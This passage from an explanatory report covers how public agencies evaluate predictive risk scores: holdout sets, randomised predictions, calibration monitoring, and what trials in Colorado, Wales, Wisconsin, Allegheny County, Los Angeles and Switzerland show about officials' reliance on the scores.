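The 20 extra dropouts from a holdout set are a tenth of the 200 that naive updating would cause the following year. But the district could also keep the old model unchanged, which causes no extra dropouts as long as the risk is still 40%. A holdout set is therefore worth the extra dropouts only if drift is a serious possibility and the agency would act on the result.

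An easier method, which Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues mention from earlier work, is to keep the higher of the old and retrained scores. The pupils would keep their 40% scores and their tutors. However, a score could then never fall, even if the risk did, and the team does not recommend the method for general use.

In practice, teachers would probably find tutors for some held-out pupils anyway. If half the held-out pupils got a tutor, about 30 would drop out, and the number of extra dropouts would fall to ten. The estimate would then be the risk under ordinary practice without a score. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, take this to be the right thing to predict. This risk is lower than the risk with no help at all, and the agency has to tell its staff which of the two the score represents.

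Refitting a model with many features takes far more than 100 cases. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues choose the size by minimising a total cost:

cost = k₁ · n + k₂(n) · (N − n)

An agency has N cases and holds out n of them. The average cost of a case is k₁ when it is decided without a score and k₂(n) when it is decided with a model trained on the n held-out cases. As n grows, k₂(n) falls, quickly at first and then slowly. Under simple assumptions, the best n grows with the square root of N, so an agency with four times as many cases needs a holdout set only twice as large. Small agencies therefore have to hold out a larger share of their cases.

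The team applied this to a score that guides doctors in prescribing aspirin against pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The best size for the holdout set was around 10,000 women. The team illustrates the danger of updating without one by describing a deliberately exaggerated case, in which a group's risk is 60% under ordinary care and 2% if nearly all of them take aspirin. A naive update would give these women a score of 2%. Their doctors would feel reassured, and the risk might rise to 70%, higher than with no score.

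### Can an agency justify withholding the score?

The usual ethical defence of a randomised trial is equipoise, meaning that experts don't know which option is better. Chislett and colleagues point out that this defence no longer applies once a score has proved helpful. The remaining argument for a holdout set is that it keeps the score accurate for everybody else. But the held-out pupils go without the score's help, mostly for the benefit of other pupils.

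Chislett and colleagues compare two medical models to argue that the harm from withholding scores depends on the decision. SPARRA predicts a patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in Scotland within a year. Family doctors weigh its score alongside much else, so withholding it would probably do little immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model updates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and a missing alert could be fatal. The team considers a holdout set indefensible for the sepsis model, even with consent.

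Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it is often unethical not to have a holdout set, because the alternatives lead to worse scores for the whole population. Their proof assumes that a more accurate score always produces better outcomes. A public agency usually has no evidence of that when it starts using a model, so the proof gives it little support. A better argument for a holdout set in the early years is that nobody yet knows whether the score helps, so the people in the set may lose nothing by going without it.

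Consent would remove part of the objection, but volunteers tend to differ from other people, so a model trained on them could be wrong for everyone else. An agency could instead hold out whole offices chosen at random. Everyone at an office would then get the same treatment, but how a family is treated might depend on its address, and a few offices may not represent the whole area.

The decision is easier for the family-support agency because its places are limited. Caseworkers would still fill all ten each month, some of them without seeing a score, so the only possible loss is that they choose less well without scores. The school district has a tutor for every pupil, so a holdout set would deny some pupils help that the district knows works. It should use one only if it has no other way to check for drift.

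Either agency should withhold only the score and leave staff free to help anyone who seems to need it. It should also tell the public that the holdout set exists. Chislett and colleagues warn that holding people out without their consent could damage trust, and the damage would surely be worse if a newspaper revealed the practice.

### Assigning predictions at random

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a direct test of whether predictions influence outcomes. The analyst gives each case a prediction of "yes" or "no" at random, then compares the outcome rates of the two groups. Drift affects both groups equally, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the predictions.

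If the outcome rates are α₀ after a "no" and α₁ after a "yes", the number of cases needed in each group is

N = 3.841 · [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where 3.841 is the cutoff for statistical significance at the 5% level. This puts the expected result exactly at the cutoff, so the test would detect the effect only about half the time. The last column of the table uses the standard formula for an 80% chance of detection.

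| Outcome rates in the two groups | Cases per group, Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula | Cases per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 41 | 82 |
| 40% and 30% | 175 | 356 |
| 10% and 8% | 1,573 | about 3,200 |

The last row is close to the family-support agency's situation. The agency would need about 6,400 families, more than ten years of referrals, and would then have to wait three years for the final outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl did not address delayed outcomes. Their test also assumes that predictions affect all cases in much the same way. If a "yes" helped some families and harmed as many others, the two groups could have equal rates.

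Giving caseworkers random scores is harder to justify ethically than using a holdout set, because they would be relying on false information rather than using other evidence without a score. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest testing before a model goes into use, but accept that this isn't an option in some settings. An agency could instead randomise only the recommendation, and only for families close to the threshold, say between 18% and 22%, where either recommendation is defensible. This would show whether recommendations affect outcomes for those families, but not for families at much higher or lower risk.

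### Monitoring calibration as outcomes come in

With a holdout set, the agency can check calibration repeatedly as outcomes become complete. The simplest way is a sliding window. The district would look at the latest 100 held-out outcomes for pupils with a score of 40%, and raise an alarm if fewer than about 30 or more than about 50 of them had dropped out. One such check has roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm, but twelve separate checks have a 46% chance of at least one.

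A sliding window can also miss a small, persistent change. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up each period's excess over the expected number of events, minus a small allowance, and resets to zero whenever it would turn negative. Suppose an agency expects five events a month, sets an allowance of one, and then records 7, 8, 7 and 8 events. No single month is remarkable, but the sum climbs from 1 to 3, 4 and 6. Feng and colleagues use a more elaborate version that tests every date on which a change might have begun. They set its alarm limits by simulating outcomes under the assumption that nothing has changed, which fixes the chance of a false alarm over a monitoring period of a set length.

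Anytime-valid tests need no fixed end date and work like a bet at fair odds. To test whether the risk among held-out pupils is still 40% or has risen to 50%, the district starts with a stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, for each pupil who drops out, and by 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, for each who stays. If the risk is still 40%, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 0.83 = 1, so the expected stake stays at 1. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the district checks. With 75 dropouts among 150 pupils, the stake would be about 21, and the district could conclude that the risk has risen.

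This test checks the overall level of risk but not the ranking. Suppose 100 people score 10% and another 100 score 40%, so the agency expects 10 events in the first group and 40 in the second. If everyone's odds double, there will be about 18 and 57. The agency then only has to raise the scores, because they still separate the two groups as well as before. If each group instead has 25 events, the total is 50, as predicted, but the scores no longer show which group is at higher risk.

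Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates these two problems for models that predict which borrowers will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many borrowers refinance at once, and the number of early repayments jumps. Xu describes the relationship between scores and outcomes with the equation

log-odds of the outcome = α + β · log-odds given by the model

where α is the level and β the slope, which expresses how strongly the outcome still depends on the score. (This β is unrelated to the one in the convergence condition.) Xu's slope test takes the number of early repayments in each month as given and considers only which loans they were. This removes α from the calculation, so a wave of refinancing cannot set off the alarm by itself. The test multiplies the evidence from month to month, and if the slope stays acceptable, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most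 5%.

Xu applied the tests to US mortgages from January 2016 to August 2025, using one model retrained every January and another left unchanged from 2015. The level alarm went off for both models in January 2018. The slope test never reached 20 for either. A second slope rule, which starts afresh every month to catch recent changes, signalled a decline in the older model in April 2018. Its guarantee is weaker, an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm, but in simulations with a constant slope, fewer than 5% of runs had a false alarm over the whole period.

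The same data give reason not to read much into monthly changes in the AUC. Xu estimates that about 70% of the variation in the retrained model's AUC in this period would have occurred even with a constant slope (interval 48% to 100%). Most of the ups and downs on a manager's chart may therefore have been unrelated to the quality of the scores.

Successful help also flattens the calibration slope. Suppose a model scores 100 people at 10% and another 100 at 40%. If the agency halves the risk of the higher-scoring group, it will see 10 and 20 events instead of 10 and 40. A flatter slope may therefore be a sign of success among people who received help because of their scores, but in a holdout set it points to drift.

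Xu had 20,000 loans to examine each month, but the family-support agency would have only five families a month if it held out a tenth of its referrals. Those families would produce about six foster placements a year, far too few to monitor the slope. The agency could still test whether the overall risk had doubled from 10% to 20%. Each placement would double the stake, and each family without one would multiply it by 8/9. If the risk had doubled, the stake would reach 20 after roughly 70 families, or 14 months of referrals. With the three-year wait for outcomes, the alarm would come a little over four years after the change. The agency could detect the change sooner by applying the test to early placements, if their usual pace has not changed.

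## Does giving officials the scores improve results?

An agency that can separate drift from the effect of its own help knows whether its scores are accurate, but it may still not know whether its staff make better decisions with them. To find out, it has to compare cases decided with the score to cases decided without it. The reliability of that comparison depends on what determined which cases were decided with the score. In studies involving public agencies, this has been a random draw, a staggered timetable, a cut-off in the score, or the date.

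### A random draw for each family

In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills used software to randomly assign each family to a score group or a comparison group the first time it was reported between November 2020 and March 2022. The family stayed in that group if it was reported again. A team of about five workers discussed each report, seeing the score only for families in the score group, and decided whether to send an investigator. The trial covered 4,681 children.

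The main outcomes came from statewide hospital records, which do not depend on the county's own decisions. The researchers' plan listed six kinds of visit that can be signs of abuse or neglect. In the table, the p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one shown if the score had no effect.

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 1,000 children without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
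|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency-room visit | 137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 79 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 12 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six fell, but none significantly on its own at the usual 5% level. An equally weighted index of the six fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The plan had not specified an index, so the researchers also tried other ways of combining the visits. A simple count of visits gave the weakest result (p = 0.10).

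The 21% fall in injury admissions has a 95% interval from a fall of about 43% to a rise of 2%. With this much uncertainty, only a fall of about 22% or more would have been statistically significant. If the true fall were 10%, most trials of this size would not produce a significant result, and any significant fall would be at least twice the true one. The direction of the Colorado result is therefore more believable than its size.

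Grimon and Mills found no clear effect on removals from home, the outcome the model predicts. Only about 2% of the children were removed during the trial, so the researchers had roughly a 20% chance of detecting even a 15% change. Better-chosen investigations could also either raise or lower the number of removals, because they could prevent some and reveal the need for others.

The same workers handled both groups, so, as in Douglas County, they could have applied what they learned from the scores to families without scores, which would make the trial understate the benefit. The trial would overstate the benefit if workers gave families with scores time or services that comparison families would otherwise have had. Comparison families did no worse on days when more of the other families had scores, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out such a shift.

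The tool cost about $280,000 over two years. Grimon and Mills estimate that it saved $1.25 million, based on about 20 fewer children in the worst 1% of the index and a public cost of $62,500 per maltreated child. This estimate is uncertain because the trial's plan did not include the worst 1% as an outcome, and some of those children had probably been maltreated before the trial. If the fall in extreme cases is real, even a quarter of the estimated saving would cover the tool's cost.

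### As many investigations, but of different children

Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not the teams had the score, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they had it. The score could still help, because a team can improve its choices among children who have the same score.

Suppose 100 reported children all score 17, and the teams can investigate 30 of them. Ten of the 100 are in serious danger because of something in the latest report, which the model does not use. Without the score, the teams spend much of their time piecing together each family's history and pick out four of the ten. With the score, which sums up that history, they spend more time on the new allegation and pick out six. They still investigate 30 children who score 17, but two more of those children are in serious danger.

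Several of the trial's findings fit this account. Among the 3,266 children whom the teams decided not to investigate, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available (p-value about 0.07). Random assignment had made the two groups alike, and no investigator visited these children, so the teams must have become better at recognising who was safe. Among the children they visited, investigators recorded injuries for about 6% when the teams did not have the score and about 11% when they did. The investigators did not see the scores, so the difference probably comes from which children the teams chose to investigate.

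When the teams had the score, they also mentioned siblings or custody in their notes about four percentage points more often, and used words such as "new" and "prior" about four points more often. Almost all the benefit occurred in difficult cases, such as those where the notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear".

Grimon and Mills suggest that the teams were judging which children would gain most from another investigation, rather than which were at highest risk. Many high-scoring children already had an open case, and investigators had visited 30% of those with the top score within the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

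The trial cannot show how much the score itself mattered. Any display that reminded teams to consider a family's history might have worked just as well. A third group of families, for whom the teams saw a plain list of earlier reports, would have tested this.

The results also give little support for a rule that every child with a top score must be investigated. Among children who scored 20 and were not investigated, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked without the tool and only 0.1 above when they had it, though the difference is again significant only at the 10% level. Teams with the tool seem to have found most of the children such a rule would have caught.

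### What 170 Black children can show

The sample included 170 Black children (3.6%). Among children with below-median scores, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children when they could not see the scores. The rates were similar when teams could see them.

A gap of 60 points is hard to attribute to chance, but its exact size is uncertain because some of the groups compared had as few as 23 Black children. A rate based on 23 decisions can easily be off by 20 points, and the error could be larger here because siblings share a decision, so there were fewer decisions than children. Across all scores, the investigation rate for Black children fell by about 13 points, though this estimate is also imprecise. Grimon and Mills saw no sign that low-scoring Black children came to more harm as a result, but they could easily have missed an increase.

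They also estimate that the tool reduced differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income by 50 to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four together, which they later traced to a problem in how their software handled variable names.

These findings count against the idea that a score trained on past decisions must widen racial gaps. They are weak evidence about what would happen in a county with a large Black population, where the families and staff habits may differ.

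### How many cases does a trial need?

Suppose a large agency wants to know whether its score lowers the rate of some outcome from 5% to 4%. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that 80 in 100 such trials would detect the fall if it were real. Here the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) / 0.0001, or about 6,700 cases in each group. An agency with 600 referrals a year would need 22 years to enrol them.

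| Fall in the outcome rate | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| 25% to 20% | 1,100 |
| 5% to 4% | 6,700 |
| 2% to 1.7% | 31,600 |

The last row is for a 15% fall in an outcome as rare as removals were in Colorado, where each group had about 2,300 children. Hospital visits were much more common, so Grimon and Mills could learn more from them.

Real trials usually need more cases than the formula gives. Siblings tend to have similar outcomes, so two children from one household provide less information than two unrelated children. With two children per household and a correlation of 0.4 between them, the value Grimon and Mills assumed, the number of cases needed per group rises by 40%, from 6,700 to about 9,400. Unread scores increase the number even more. If staff look at only 73% of the scores and the others have no effect, the rate falls to 4.27% instead of 4%, and the trial needs about 13,000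 cases per group even without siblings.

*Douglas County Decision Aid*, from the Centre for Social Data Analytics, describes a year-long trial in Douglas County. Grimon and Mills report that the trial's evaluators, Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but lacked the statistical power to detect effects on what happened to families afterwards. They attribute this to the pandemic and the method of randomisation.

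Douglas County randomly chose which teams would have scores each day, so a family could move from one group to the other when someone reported it again. If half the teams have scores, a family first seen by a team without them has a 75% chance of getting a team with scores at least once if it is reported twice more. This makes the two groups more alike and shrinks any difference in later outcomes. The Colorado trial avoided this by keeping each family in its first group. The Douglas County trial would probably have missed a useful effect, so its result is not evidence that the score failed to help children.

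### Introducing the score in stages

An agency that has already decided to use a score everywhere can still randomise the order in which its offices receive it. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. Every office starts without the score, and more offices get it at each step until all have it.

The table shows an invented example with three offices. Emergency visits per 100 people are rising by one each quarter for reasons unrelated to the score, and giving officials the score lowers them by two.

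| Office | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 9 (score) | 10 (score) | 11 (score) |
| East | 10 | 11 | 10 (score) | 11 (score) |
| South | 10 | 11 | 12 | 11 (score) |

The score reduces visits by two per office each quarter. In the second quarter, North has nine visits with the score, and the other offices have 11 each without it. The overall averages, 10.7 without the score and 10.3 with it, hide most of this effect because the quarters with the score come later, when visits are higher everywhere. By the fourth quarter every office has the score, so there is no office left to compare with and the analysis depends on estimating the trend correctly.

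Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues used this design in south Wales for *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (2018). The tool, PRISM, gave family doctors each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. The team invited 77 practices, and 32 volunteered. They grouped these into 11 clusters, randomized the order in which the clusters received the tool, and followed 230,099 patients between February 2013 and September 2014.

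PRISM predicted about as well as similar models, with an AUC of 0.75. It was meant to help doctors prevent emergency admissions, but admissions rose by 1% after its introduction. Attendances at emergency departments rose by 3%, outpatient visits by 5% and time in hospital by 3%. The health service spent £76 more per patient a year (interval £46 to £106), although the tool cost only 11p per patient in the first year. Death rates did not change. Patients who answered a survey reported slightly better physical health but were slightly less satisfied with their care.

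Snooks and colleagues suggest that the PRISM tool alerted doctors to unmet needs and made them more willing to send patients to hospital. Some of the extra admissions may have been good for patients, though the trial produced little evidence of that. Doctors also had few alternatives to hospital. The health service had planned to give practices more access to community teams, but this did not happen. Practices logged in to PRISM only about eight times each on average, mostly to print lists of patients.

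Practices printed the lists because the Welsh health service was paying them to identify and review the 0.5% of patients at highest risk. Practices in the trial did not have to start these reviews until they received PRISM. The trial therefore tested the score and the reviews together, and cannot show the effect of the score alone.

The size of the rise also depends on how it is calculated. The 1% figure comes from an analysis of the logarithm of one plus each patient's admission rate, which the team used because a few patients have very many admissions. Without the logarithm, the adjusted rise was five admissions per 1,000 patients a year, from about 160, or about 3%.

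For the two highest-risk groups, admissions fell slightly in plain numbers but rose on the logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to patients with many admissions. If one patient goes from no admissions to two and another from eight to five, the total falls from eight to seven, but the average logarithm rises. Snooks and colleagues conclude that admissions increased at every level of risk, a conclusion that is too strong for the patients the tool was mainly meant to help.

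The cost estimate relies heavily on statistical adjustment. Before the team adjusted for age, season, trend and other factors, average costs were only £13 higher with the tool than without it. The narrow intervals probably also understate the uncertainty, because the team randomised 11 clusters rather than 230,099 individual patients, and a local change in one cluster could affect thousands of people. The trial gives good reason to doubt that a score alone will reduce admissions, but weaker evidence of how much harm or expense the tool caused.

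In Colorado, teams used the score to help make a decision they already had to make, and they could choose an investigation. The Welsh doctors received a list and had to work out what to do with it. This difference may explain the different results, but that is a guess because the trials also differ in many other ways.

### On either side of a cut-off

Wisconsin's education department gave schools a prediction of whether each middle-school pupil would graduate from high school on time, and labelled each pupil as low, moderate or high risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders who had since reached graduation age. The AUC was 0.80. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and under 70% of those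 labelled high risk.

The predictions were too pessimistic, and more so for White pupils. Among pupils who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, White pupils had scores of around 35% and other pupils around 60%. A school that offered help to pupils with the lowest scores first would have reached these White pupils before the others, although both groups needed help equally.

The team tested whether the labels helped by comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-offs, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. The software labelled pupils high-risk if their predicted chance of graduation was below about 75.5%. Pupils at 75% and 76% differ very little, but the department advised schools to act on the high-risk label first. If the label leads to useful help, graduation rates should jump at the cut-off.

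The estimated graduation rate was 4.8 percentage points higher with the high-risk label than with the moderate-risk label (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6), and 2.2 points higher with the moderate-risk label than with the low-risk label (−2.7 to 7.1). These results are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a small harm. The estimate for the high-risk label used only the 1,888 pupils within one point of the cut-off, less than 1% of the total, so even ten years of statewide predictions were not enough to show whether the label helped.

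A larger sample would narrow the interval, but two other limits would remain. First, the method measures the label's effect only near the cut-off, and a pupil with a 40% chance of graduating may benefit much more or much less. Second, it compares labels within a system that every school could use, rather than schools with and without the system. Suppose a school has one tutor, and the label moves the tutor from a pupil at 76% to a pupil at 75%. If the second pupil gains as much as the first loses, graduation rates would jump at the cut-off even though no more pupils graduated overall.

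*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that the department, which ran the system until 2023, did not tell schools how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what help pupils received. So if the labels had no effect, nobody can tell whether schools ignored them, had no help to offer, or offered help that did not work.

Randomised trials of other early-warning systems have been only slightly more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial in 73 Midwestern schools with about 38,000 pupils. After a year, schools with a system had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions and no fewer pupils with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to follow most pupils from an early warning to graduation.

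Perdomo and colleagues also question whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and information about schools and districts alone could identify pupils about as suitable for help as those identified by individual scores. They assume that help works equally well for every pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. If tutoring works best for pupils who have just started missing lessons, an individual score could still be useful. But an agency should compare its score with a cheaper way of choosing people, not only with having no system.

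### When the model or the cut-off changes

Comparisons at a cut-off become harder if the agency changes the cut-off or the model. Suppose the family-support agency raises its cut-off from 20% to 22% in July because referrals have increased. A family at 21% would get a recommendation in June but not in August. If the agency also retrains the model, a different kind of family will score 21%.

*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) proposes a solution in which the analyst calculates what each person would have scored under the different versions of the model and cut-off used so far. Two people with similar sets of scores are comparable, even if the rules favoured treatment when one arrived but not when the other did. The analyst compares such people to estimate the effect of treatment at the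 current cut-off.

The team tested the method on simulated patients in a heart-disease prevention programme with room for 30% of them. The risk cut-off for referral started at 10% and rose to about 18% to keep referrals at 30% of patients. The method estimated that a referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points (interval 19.3 to 28.8), and the true effect in the simulation was 24.7.

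The method is hard for a public agency to use. It needs every old model version and the original inputs for every case. It assumes that everyone above the cut-off gets the referral and nobody below it does, but caseworkers often use their discretion. It also assumes that the people and the way they respond to help do not change over time, so it can handle a new model but not the drift that may have made one necessary.

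### Allegheny County, before and after

The easiest study to carry out compares results before and after an agency introduces a score. In August 2016, Allegheny County began showing a score to the staff who screen calls to its child-protection hotline, and by December the tool was fully in use. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children from the period before with about 34,000 from the period after.

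They allowed for existing trends with an interrupted time series. Suppose the share of investigations that lead to further action was 40%, 41% and 42% over the last three months. The trend predicts 43% for the next month. If officials start receiving the scores that month and the share is 47%, the estimated effect is the four-point difference from the trend, not the five-point rise from the month before.

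After the county introduced the tool, a larger share of investigations led to further action or to another report within 60 days. Part of this gain faded over time, and faster for Black children. A slightly larger share of the children whom the county did not investigate may have been reported again within 60 days. The share of children investigated stopped falling. The evaluators found no significant change in how consistently different screeners decided.

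The county made other changes on the same date that it introduced the score. It had required a home visit before screeners could dismiss a report about a family with a child under seven, and it lowered this age to four. It began requiring visits to some other families, such as those with four or more reports in two years and no investigation. Screeners, who had mainly gathered information for their supervisors, also started recommending decisions. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince therefore attribute the results to the tool "and associated policies". To account for an earlier change in state law, at the end of 2014, they analysed the months before it separately, but they could not do this for changes that came with the tool.

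Another weakness is that the outcomes depend on the county's own staff, who decide whether to take further action. The rise could mean that screeners were finding more families in need, or that staff had become more willing to intervene. Hospital records, like those in the Colorado trial, would have helped to distinguish the two.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied racial gaps in the same county with data from 2010 to 2020. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change for reports involving Black children with the change for those involving white children, so a new policy that affects both groups equally doesn't affect the estimate. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children than reports involving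 white children. That gap shrank by 2.0 points after the county began using the tool. Among reports with the same score and similar circumstances, the gap was 5.9 points before the tool and shrank by 2.7 points.

The method can still mislead if something else affects the two groups differently, such as a separate effort to reduce racial bias. Rittenhouse and colleagues added another comparison for decisions made after an investigation had begun. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, as opposed to neglect, whatever the score. If racial gaps had narrowed equally for abuse reports, the tool could not have been the reason, but they narrowed much more for the reports that the score could influence. The gap in removals within three months shrank by 3.1 points, about three-quarters of its earlier size.

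This makes the tool a more plausible cause, but it does not show that families were better off. Among reports with the highest scores, the 10.6-point racial gap in investigations shrank by 8.8 points, apparently because the county investigated more white families. The software recommends investigating these reports by default, and a supervisor has to approve any decision not to. Whether the change was an improvement depends on whether those investigations protected children, and the researchers make no claim about that. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool for the county.

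Their findings are also hard to reconcile with those of Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, who found that the tool and its associated policies did more to halt the fall in investigations for Black children than for white children. The first evaluation's data end before November 2018, when the county replaced the original model, so later versions may account for some of the difference. Racial gaps in investigations narrowed in both the Colorado trial and the later Allegheny study. In Colorado, they narrowed because teams investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, whereas in Allegheny County the clearest change was in investigations of high-scoring white families.

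### Los Angeles is waiting for its outcomes

Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit uses a model to find people likely to lose their homes and contacts them before they ask for help. The model draws on records such as emergency-room visits, arrests and food assistance, and the people it identifies have about a one-in-four chance of becoming homeless within 18 months, according to LAist. Case managers offer them support and money, which averages $6,469 per household, according to Los Angeles County (2025).

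The California Policy Lab at UCLA, which built the model, is also running the randomised trial. Its page *Evaluation of LA County Homelessness Prevention Unit* still listed the study as ongoing in August 2026. The county expects results in 2027, though County News had earlier reported 2026. The county also randomises how much money people receive ($4,000 or $6,000 for single people), so the study may show whether the larger sum is worth paying.

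In *New Report*, the lab announced that participants in the pilot, which preceded the trial, were 71% less likely than similar people who did not enrol to enter a shelter or have contact with street outreach teams within 18 months. But the study was not randomized. It compared 335 people who enrolled with 1,285 who were eligible but did not take part, according to Wave Publication's *Los Angeles homelessness prevention program shows mixed results in early study*.

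People who answer a call from the county and complete the paperwork may have steadier lives than those who cannot be reached. Suppose that, without help, 15% of those who enrol and 28% of those who don't would become homeless. A programme that had no effect would then appear to cut homelessness by almost half. The lab's director told LAist that 90% of people finish the programme still housed, but without a comparison group this is weak evidence that the programme works. If the model is right about their risk, about 75% would avoid homelessness for 18 months without help, and more would over a shorter period.

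The trial should remove this problem by comparing people the county refers to the unit with similar people it does not refer. Because the risk is so high, the trial could detect a fall in homelessness from 25% to 20% with about 1,100 people in each group. A good result would show that the programme helps the people the model selects, but not that the model selects better than a social worker or a simple rule could. To learn that, the county would have to fill some of the places at random from the model's list and others from the social workers' referrals, and compare homelessness among people on both lists, including those who did not get a place.

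## How far do officials rely on the scores?

An agency may wait years to learn whether its scores improve results, but it can find out within months whether they change what its officials do. The scores cannot help anyone if they change no decisions, but officials who follow them without checking will act on the model's mistakes.

### Reliance and adherence

Reliance is how much seeing a score changes officials' decisions. To measure it, an agency hides the score for a random subset of cases, then compares decisions made with and without it on cases that have the same score. Suppose a child-protection hotline receives 1,000 reports with a score of 18, and its software recommends investigating all of them. Staff investigate 60% of the 500 reports where they see the score and 52% of the 500 where they don't. Reliance at that score is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to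 14.

Officials followed 60% of the recommendations they were shown, a share known as adherence. Staff would have investigated about 52% of these families anyway, so the 60% does not mean that the software settled most of the decisions.

The agency has to measure reliance separately for high and low scores. If the investigation rate rises 8 percentage points for high-scoring reports and falls 8 points for an equal number of low-scoring ones, the overall rate stays the same, and a manager might conclude that nobody uses the score. Even at a single score, a rise of 8 points could mean that staff added 8 investigations per 100 reports, or that they added 20 and dropped 12. Offsetting changes like these may explain the Colorado trial, where investigation rates at each score barely moved but the teams seem to have chosen different children to investigate.

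Recording decisions before and after the score appears, as Douglas County's procedure allows, is not enough on its own and is best combined with randomly hiding scores. People who have just written down a decision may be reluctant to change it, and this method misses any influence the score would have had on the discussion.

An agency with a holdout set already has the cases it needs for the comparison and doesn't have to wait for their outcomes. But only about 120 families a year reach the family-support agency's threshold. If it hid half of those scores, after a year its estimate of reliance could still be off by about 18 percentage points either way.

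### Officers followed random advice just as often

In the Swiss refugee trial, officers followed 96.5% of GeoMatch's recommendations and 97.3% of the random ones in the comparison group. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. If officers had been checking each recommendation against the refugee's job prospects, they should have rejected the random ones more often.

So the high adherence does not show that anyone checked the advice. The officers had little to check it against, because their files lacked the refugees' education and work experience, so high adherence is not evidence of carelessness either. Bansak and colleagues report that many of the officers' written reasons for overriding a recommendation concerned family ties, family-reunification rules or medical needs. The officers could recognize a canton that was unsuitable for one of these reasons, but not one where the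 refugee was unlikely to find work.

Officials relied very heavily on GeoMatch's recommendations, placing 96.5% of GeoMatch cases in the recommended canton. Only 8.5% of comparison cases went to the canton that GeoMatch would have recommended, mostly by coincidence.

Adherence was also no lower when the model wasn't working. The trial's figures imply that officers followed about 98% of GeoMatch's recommendations in 2020 and 2021, when they brought no measurable gain in months worked, and about 96% in the two later years, when they did.

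### What caseworkers said when they saw a score

Child-protection teams in Douglas County behaved very differently. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings that the county filmed soon after it introduced its tool. The teams discussed 207 reports for an average of 12 minutes each and had scores for only some of them. None of the researchers had helped develop the tool.

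Caseworkers paid most attention to very high and very low scores. When such a score matched their decision, they said it "sounds about right" and moved on. They dismissed scores in the middle; one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called middling scores "useless". The screen also showed the predicted chance that a child would be placed in care, from under 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20, but the teams discussed only the 1–20 score. Grimon and Mills noticed the same habit in the Colorado trial. An agency might do better to make the percentage more prominent, because a 12 does not mean that placement is as likely as not, even though it looks neutral on a scale of 20.

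When a score contradicted their decision, caseworkers usually explained it away. Some explanations were sound. They said the model put too much weight on a family's past and did not account for the new allegation, and the model did lack data on the allegation. They dismissed four reports partly because a social worker or counsellor was already involved with the family. Other explanations were guesses. Caseworkers attributed some high scores to a parent's drinking and expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the model did not use those records. Some admitted they had not read the training materials.

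Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a team had decided to dismiss an ambiguous report of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had dismissed an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. The score was 20, and a caseworker said, "I don't feel comfortable". The team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed a single investigation of both reports. Both changes favoured investigation. In the larger Douglas County trial, teams also investigated slightly more high-risk cases when they had the scores.

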